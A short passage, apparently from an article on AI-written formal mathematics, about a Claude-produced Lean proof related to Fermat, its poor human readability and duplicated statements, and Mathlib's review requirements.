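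Mathematicians also want proofs that people can understand and maintain, which the kernel can't check. Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can understand. Claude itself judged that the Fermat proof is not readable as mathematics, and about two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat a statement from another file word for word. Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, and its reviewers judge whether a definition is general enough and whether others can maintain the code. Around 3,000 proposed changes to Mathlib were open when Buzzard wrote about the Fermat proof.
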